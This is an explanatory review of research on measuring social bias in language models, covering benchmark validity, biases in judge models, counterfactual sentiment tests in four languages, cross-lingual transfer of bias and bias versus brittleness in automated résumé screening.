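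Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, call a bias measure actionable to the degree that its results enable informed decisions, such as retraining a model or refusing to release it. Their example is Amazon's experimental résumé-screening system, which ranked women lower than men. Amazon found that the system penalised résumés containing the word "women's", so it knew who was affected and what to edit. It later abandoned the system. A single bias score without a scale or an ideal value would have been much less useful.

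They reviewed 146 papers that proposed bias measures. In 25 per cent, they could not tell what the authors meant by bias, and 47 per cent mentioned no intended use. Their examples of underspecified constructs include "immigrant bias", from another 2023 paper by Goldfarb-Tarrant. They write that only 28 papers discussed reliability, but their breakdown by motivation gives 59, which is still less than half.

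### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later reviews give little sign that these habits have changed. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing large language models) on bias and many other subjects. About half of the benchmark papers discussed whether their benchmark was valid, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

More tests now exist in other languages. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, adapted the 2023 survey's categories and found 124 multilingual or non-English bias benchmarks in papers published up to the end of 2024. These covered 67 languages, but not Hausa or Javanese, which are among the world's 35 most widely spoken. Only 36 per cent of the benchmarks came with an explicit account of how their designers had dealt with cultural differences. South Korean and Swedish researchers, for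 instance, merged race with ethnicity and nationality because the American category did not fit their countries.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them. If two benchmarks both measure gender bias, they should rank the models in a similar order. But a benchmark's gender scores correlated far more with its own race scores than with another benchmark's gender scores, with a difference of 0.72 in average correlation. This suggests that a benchmark's design affects the ranking more than the bias it is supposed to measure.

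Their most practical finding is that accuracy on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), and the result also held for models released since October 2024. In one example, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also just be reasoning badly.

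Desai and colleagues checked 11 commercial model releases from April 2025 to March 2026 and found that three reported BBQ accuracy. BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Higher accuracy could mean that a new model reasons better, with no change in its bias. Weak agreement between bias benchmarks is harder to interpret, because "bias" may cover several things that need not rise and fall together.

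### Language models as judges

Free text is harder to score than multiple-choice answers, and human raters are slow and expensive, so many developers now have a second language model judge the output. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that those scored by a judge model ranked models similarly even when they were supposed to measure different things.

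In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) examined 11 such judges, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The judges' task was to pick the safer of two answers. The 576 prompts concerned misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material, so the results cover safety judgements in general, not just social bias.

In one experiment, the researchers paired an answer with a copy that began with an apology but was otherwise identical, so the judge should have declared a tie. Most judges preferred the apologetic copy. For GPT-4 Turbo, the net preference was up to 98 per cent, where 100 would mean choosing it every time. Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, and the judges seem to have treated the apology itself as a sign of safety.

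The effect was smaller under more realistic conditions. When judges compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Changing the order of the answers shifted the win rate by up to about 30 points. Either effect is large enough to reverse a close comparison between models.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant show that checking how often a judge agrees with people, as developers usually do, isn't enough to validate it. In their study, judges agreed with people 62 to 71 per cent of the time, and those with higher agreement were not necessarily harder to mislead. If most of the safe answers in a dataset contain an apology, a judge can agree with people just by looking for apologies, and it will fail on answers without them.

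The researchers also tried juries, in which several models vote. The best jury combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. It did well partly because Sonnet and Llama tended to favour opposite positions in the pair. It was more robust than most single judges and agreed well with people, but apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts. Command R Plus, the judge least affected by apologies, comes from Cohere, where both researchers worked. They suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of which answer is safer.

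Judges do have an advantage in reliability. *Flaw or Artifact?* compared seven models using 12 versions of each prompt. The models' rankings were more consistent across versions when a judge model scored the answers than under rigid answer matching, which can reject a correct answer for its wording. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) uses a judge to score social bias and cautions that the judge may share the stereotypes it is supposed to detect.

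The language of the answer also affects the score. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested judges in 23 languages and found them more lenient in languages with less training data. When GPT-4.1 mini judged safety with the same pass mark for every language, the gap in pass rates between languages was almost 20 percentage points. It was among the most lenient in Hindi and Hebrew and among the strictest in English. A model could therefore appear safer in Hindi than in English only because the judge was more lenient.

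## Testing for harm in applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant's alternative to relying on an unproven bias score is to test the application itself. Put in steps, the argument in her papers is:

1. A language system harms people through what it does in use.
2. The same bias inside a model can have different effects in different uses.
3. No known internal score reliably predicts those effects.
4. Anyone who claims that a system is fair therefore has to name a use and a harm, and test the whole system for that harm.

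Suppose a model associates nursing with women. A translation tool that uses the model may refer to a male nurse as "she", and a system that places job advertisements may show fewer nursing vacancies to men. The association probably has no effect in a spelling checker.

The argument depends heavily on the third step. If a team showed that an internal score predicted unfair treatment in one application, the team could rely on the score for that application, even though the first two steps would still be true.

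### Cost and general-purpose models

Testing an application takes more work than scoring an embedding, because a team has to build the system and few datasets have the demographic labels that the test needs. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conceded in 2021 that this "may seem onerous", but argued that finding a setting where an intrinsic metric works may take as much work. That search also requires application tests, because only they can show whether the metric predicts bias in the application. The argument is weaker for a company that expects to test hundreds of versions of one system. It could do the search once and then use the intrinsic metric on each version, as long as the metric still predicted application bias when the system changed.

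General-purpose models raise a different problem, because the developer of a chatbot can't list everything people will do with it, let alone test it all. A general bias test would help only if its results carried over to particular uses. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested whether they do for stereotypes about gender and occupation. It compared seven language models on three standard tests and on three realistic tasks: writing children's bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The model that looked least biased on the standard tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict.

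The study covered only seven models and one kind of bias, but it gives developers little reason to substitute a general test for tests of specific uses. They can test the most common uses and those where errors would do the most damage, and leave the rest to companies that build products on the model. A developer who does this can claim only that the model passed in the uses tested, not that it is fair in general.

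Ungless (2025), in *Oh, the humanity!*, a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, goes further and argues that researchers should switch from studying social bias to studying real-world harms. Ungless, who co-wrote the 2023 survey of bias tests with Goldfarb-Tarrant, writes that researchers use bias as a proxy for harm, but "it is often a very poor one". On this view, even a performance gap in a finished application is incomplete evidence of harm, because the harm also depends on who deploys the system, how people interpret its output and how they respond. Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiments measure what a system produces, but not its effects on people, such as whether someone gets or loses a job.

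### Counterfactual tests in four languages

A counterfactual test changes only a demographic term in an input and checks whether the output changes. In *Bias Beyond English* (2023), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues built such tests for sentiment analysis in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. Most research on bias in sentiment analysis had covered only English.

One pair of sentences is "The conversation with him was irritating" and "The conversation with her was irritating". The emotion is the same, so an unbiased system should give both the same score. The researchers took their sentence templates from an English test that Kiritchenko and Mohammad published in 2018, and adapted them with native speakers. German needed the right noun endings, for example, and Spanish expresses some emotions with "to be" and others with "to have". The team checked 200 examples per language by hand,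 made corrections and then repeated the check. Working out the process took about a week, but translation took only about four hours per language.

All four languages have a gender test. Each of them, like the English original, has between 2,880 and 4,928 gender pairs. The German and Japanese corpora also cover racial minorities and immigrants, using terms such as "Turk" and "Korean", and the Spanish one uses first names associated with migrants. The researchers tested only gender in Chinese because they had no comparable source for that language.

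In most of the racial pairs, the researchers left the majority group unnamed, because people rarely write "the white person". A German pair may therefore compare "him" with "the Turk". This sounds natural, but it replaces a pronoun with a noun, and that grammatical difference could cause some of the change in score.

The system scores each sentence from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The bias measure is the average difference across all *N* pairs:

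$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[R(s_i\mid A=a)-R(s_i\mid A=b)\bigr]$$

Here *R* is the score, *a* is the privileged group and *b* is the minoritised group. If a sentence scores 4 with "him" and 1 with "her", that pair contributes 3. A positive average means bias against the minoritised group, and a negative one means bias against the privileged group.

The researchers' graphs shade the area within 0.12 of zero. Scores run from 1 to 5, so 0.12 is 3 per cent of the range. A bias of that size is equivalent to taking one point off twelve of every hundred reviews that mention a minority, or to dropping three of every hundred from 5 to 1. The 3 per cent figure comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who found that a system's average bias was at most that share of its score range. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and warn that a value inside the shaded area may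 still be unacceptable in some applications.

They used the test to find out whether pre-training makes sentiment systems more biased. Their baseline was a support vector machine, a simple classifier based on which words a review contains and trained only on labelled Amazon reviews. They compared it with versions of BERT that were pre-trained on text in each language and then trained on the same reviews.

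The baseline had the most bias on average in every language, for both gender and race, though sometimes the bias was against men. The two kinds of system also made different errors. When a German sentence mentioned a minority, the baseline often switched from very positive to very negative, while BERT made smaller changes, such as neutral to negative. BERT also made more errors in the opposite direction, which partly cancelled out in the average, so the researchers also tabulated the scores of each pair.

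BERT is also a different and more powerful kind of classifier than the baseline, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training. BERT's F1 scores on ordinary reviews were between 0.56 and 0.65, compared with 0.38 to 0.53 for the baseline. Some of the baseline's extreme changes may reflect its poor overall performance.

### Importing bias from other languages

BERT still needed labelled reviews in each language, and many languages have few of them. Developers can avoid collecting more through zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, which means pre-training a model on many languages, training it on English reviews and then using it in another language, such as Japanese. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) tested whether this method also brings bias into the new language. They compared three types of model on the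 same counterfactual pairs, plus the English ones.

| Model | Pre-training text | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual (mono-T) | Target language | Target language |
| Multilingual (mono-XLT) | Many languages | Target language |
| Zero-shot (ZS-XLT) | Many languages | English |

Developers would rarely build the multilingual model in the middle row, but it lets the researchers separate two possible causes of added bias. It differs from the monolingual model in its pre-training, so any extra bias probably comes from the multilingual text. The zero-shot model differs from it in using labelled reviews in English, so those reviews are the likely source of any further increase.

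The second comparison does not isolate the effect of language, because the zero-shot model trained on more than 2 million English reviews, over ten times as many as the other models had.

Zero-shot models were usually more biased than monolingual ones, but the pattern and its apparent cause varied.

| Language | Gender bias compared with the monolingual model | Racial or migrant bias in the zero-shot model |
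|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Higher, mainly from pre-training | About the same |
| Chinese | Higher, mainly from English reviews | Not tested |
| English | Higher, mainly from pre-training | About the same |
| German | Lower, mainly from pre-training | Higher, mainly from pre-training |
| Spanish | Lower, mainly from pre-training | Higher, mainly from English reviews |

The researchers predicted that a model trained only on German or Spanish would pick up more gender information than a multilingual model, because both languages mark gender on many words. They expected the reverse for Japanese, Chinese and English, which mark gender less. The prediction held for all five languages, but that is a small sample, and the languages differ in many other ways. Higher bias does not always mean bias against women. In Japanese, the monolingual model had almost no gender bias, while the other two models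 were biased against men.

The results for race surprised the researchers more. They had expected racial prejudice to be too culture-specific to transfer between languages, but it rose sharply in German. They suggest, but did not test, that German may share some prejudices, such as those against Arabs, with other Western languages in the pre-training data, while prejudice against Okinawans in Japan has no English equivalent. Unlike gender bias, average racial bias never went against the privileged group in any language or model.

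The study also found that models differing only in their random starting values performed equally well on ordinary reviews but had quite different amounts of bias, so testing a single copy of a model can mislead. The researchers therefore trained each model five times and took a majority vote.

These results support the call in Goldfarb-Tarrant's thesis to examine whole systems, since testing only the pre-trained model would have missed the bias that appeared with the English reviews. But sentiment analysis is usually one component of a larger product. A shop might use it to rank reviews, or an employer to monitor complaints. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that without a specific application they can measure bias but can't tell which harms it would cause.

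### Résumé screening

Hiring is a specific application with an obvious allocational harm. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Goldfarb-Tarrant co-wrote, tests two stages of an automated hiring process. The researchers based the process on interviews with several companies that use language models in hiring, but they could not name the companies. In the first stage, an embedding model ranks résumés by how closely they match a job advertisement. In the second, a language model summarises the highest-ranked résumés for a recruiter.

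The researchers had Cohere's Command-R model write 525 résumés for 22 professions, using real résumés as examples. They added 1,175 from a public dataset and chose 154 job advertisements from LinkedIn. None of the résumés had names, so the researchers gave each one a first name typical of Black women, White women, Black men or White men in the United States. They used 100 first names per group, and the surname was always Williams.

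#### Summaries

Six language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, summarised the résumés. The researchers measured each summary's reading ease, reading time, positivity, subjectivity and regard (the attitude it expresses towards a group). They ran statistical tests for systematic differences between summaries of the same résumé under different names, and calculated the percentage of tests that found a difference.

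Changing the gender of the name made almost no difference. Changing the race produced significant differences for every model except Command-R, and Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average, with significant differences in 16.76 per cent of tests. The paper's headline figure is up to 20 per cent, which the researchers describe in their discussion as roughly 20 per cent of remaining candidates "being depicted in less preferable ways". The measure can't show this, because it counts statistical tests rather than candidates and ignores which group the difference favours.

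To check whether their five measures mattered to recruiters, the researchers showed six human resources professionals 200 pairs of summaries. The summaries in each pair differed in one respect, such as whether they gave figures for a candidate's achievements. Most of the professionals had preferences, though not always the same ones, and the automated measures also detected differences between the summaries. But the researchers had made these summaries differ on purpose, so the check does not show that the smaller differences caused by a name would change a recruiter's decision.

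#### Rankings

For the ranking stage, the researchers tested four embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. Their main measure, exclusion, is the share of the top *n* résumés that drop out of the top *n* after an edit:

$$\text{exclusion}_n=\frac{\text{number of top-}n\text{ résumés ranked below }n\text{ after the edit}}{n}$$

Exclusion is the percentage of top-ranked résumés that drop out of the top group when the names on them change. If two of the top five drop out, exclusion is 40 per cent. Average exclusion was 45.75 per cent for the top five. Across the top 5, 10 and 100, it was 31.78 per cent for changes of gender and 31.66 per cent for changes of race.

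They also checked whether the four groups appeared equally often among the highest-ranked résumés. With Mistral's model, White men were the largest group 72.73 per cent of the time and White women 5.19 per cent. With Cohere's, White women were the largest group 48.05 per cent of the time and Black men 3.90 per cent. An employer could therefore change which applicants have an advantage by switching suppliers.

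In another experiment, the researchers had Command-R add awards, mentoring and clubs to résumés to match each applicant's supposed identity. Exclusion rose by a further 16.41 percentage points when a White applicant became Black, but by only 2.90 points in the other direction. The additions also changed the applicants' experience. In a published example, Command-R gave "Latoya Williams" experience mentoring aspiring product managers at Meta and made "Heather Williams" the co-founder of a club for women in technology. A ranking system could reasonably score these differently, so this result is weaker evidence of bias than one from changing only the name.

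### Bias or brittleness

Replacing a name with another from the same group, such as one White woman's name with another's, caused about as much exclusion as changing gender or race. The exclusion figures alone therefore do not establish severe discrimination, since edits that should not matter had similar effects. Formatting changes could have an even larger effect. With Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 72.76 per cent of the top five, while changing male names to female ones removed 63.28 per cent.

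A system is brittle if it reacts strongly to irrelevant edits of any kind. Suppose that changing "Heather" to either "Latoya" or "Molly" removes 45 of every 100 top résumés. Race then adds nothing to the effect of changing the name, although the result for "Latoya" alone would look like racial bias. Many of the invented résumés were also for similar technology jobs, so their scores may have been close enough for a tiny change to reorder them.

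Comparing the effects of changing male names to female and female names to male gives better evidence of bias, because random instability should affect men's and women's résumés about equally. With Mistral's model, 63.28 per cent of top-five résumés dropped out of the top five when male names became female, but only 27.93 per cent did when female names became male. This fits the model's tendency to put White men at the top, and random instability alone would not explain it. With the other three models, changing female names to male had the larger effect.

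Seshadri and colleagues point out that an applicant loses the opportunity whatever the cause. The remedy still depends on the cause. Removing an association between race and skill would not help a system that also reacts to line breaks, and standardising the layout would not help one that consistently prefers men.

Deleting names may not be enough either. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that demographic information could still be recovered from résumé prose at a rate of 0.757. It also found that forcing a model to choose between two résumés, a common test for bias, could produce a large false gap. The test's format and the order of the résumés created a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, where 1 would mean equal selection.

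Other recent work confirms that résumé screening can be unstable without any demographic change. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote the résumés of 102 invented candidates without changing their qualifications, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. They tested six small open models. The most accurate, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher 78.1 per cent of the time, but the rewriting changed 29.6 per cent of its choices between two candidates. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 64.4 and 41.4 per cent.

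Bias tests need a baseline for ordinary variation between runs. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million résumé summaries with four models and ran every version twice under the same name. Wording varied slightly more between names than between repeat runs, especially in the sentence that judged the candidate's suitability. Average sentiment hardly changed. In a simulated hiring process, they mostly found what they call symmetric instability, in which a name can change the outcome but no group consistently gains or loses. Comparing group averages could miss this completely.

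Their baseline and the one in the hiring study measure different things. Repeating the same name measures random variation in the model's output, while swapping names within a group measures sensitivity to names in general. A researcher who only repeats the same name could mistake a reaction to any new name for a reaction to race.

### Goldfarb-Tarrant's own standards

The hiring study covers a specific use and harm, but it does not test the whole system. The researchers assessed ranking and summarising separately, so their warning that bias could build up across the two stages is an inference. Two of the four researchers worked at Cohere, whose Command-R model wrote the invented résumés and then did best in the summary test. Cohere's embedding model had the lowest exclusion but did worst on the balance of groups among the top résumés. The researchers published their data and code, so others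 can check the results.

All three studies use some methods that, according to the 2023 survey, researchers should justify. The sentiment tests use short template sentences. Earlier research had found that small changes to templates can alter the results, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise anyone extending the tests to try several paraphrases. Names are an imperfect stand-in for race or gender because they also suggest age, class and region. The researchers avoided names in most of the sentiment tests, but the hiring study depends on them. When it swaps names within a group, it matches them for frequency to limit the effect of how common they are. All the gender tests cover only men and women.

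The studies also assume that an unbiased system would give the same result after the edit. That is reasonable for a name on a résumé, but passing the test does not make a system good at hiring. A model that ranked résumés only by length would pass if the names were equally long.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that their tests have only "positive predictive power". The tests can reveal the biases they cover but can't rule out others, so a system could pass and still cause harm. An employer whose software passed every test in the hiring study still wouldn't know how it treats Asian, older or non-binary applicants, or anyone applying in a language other than English.
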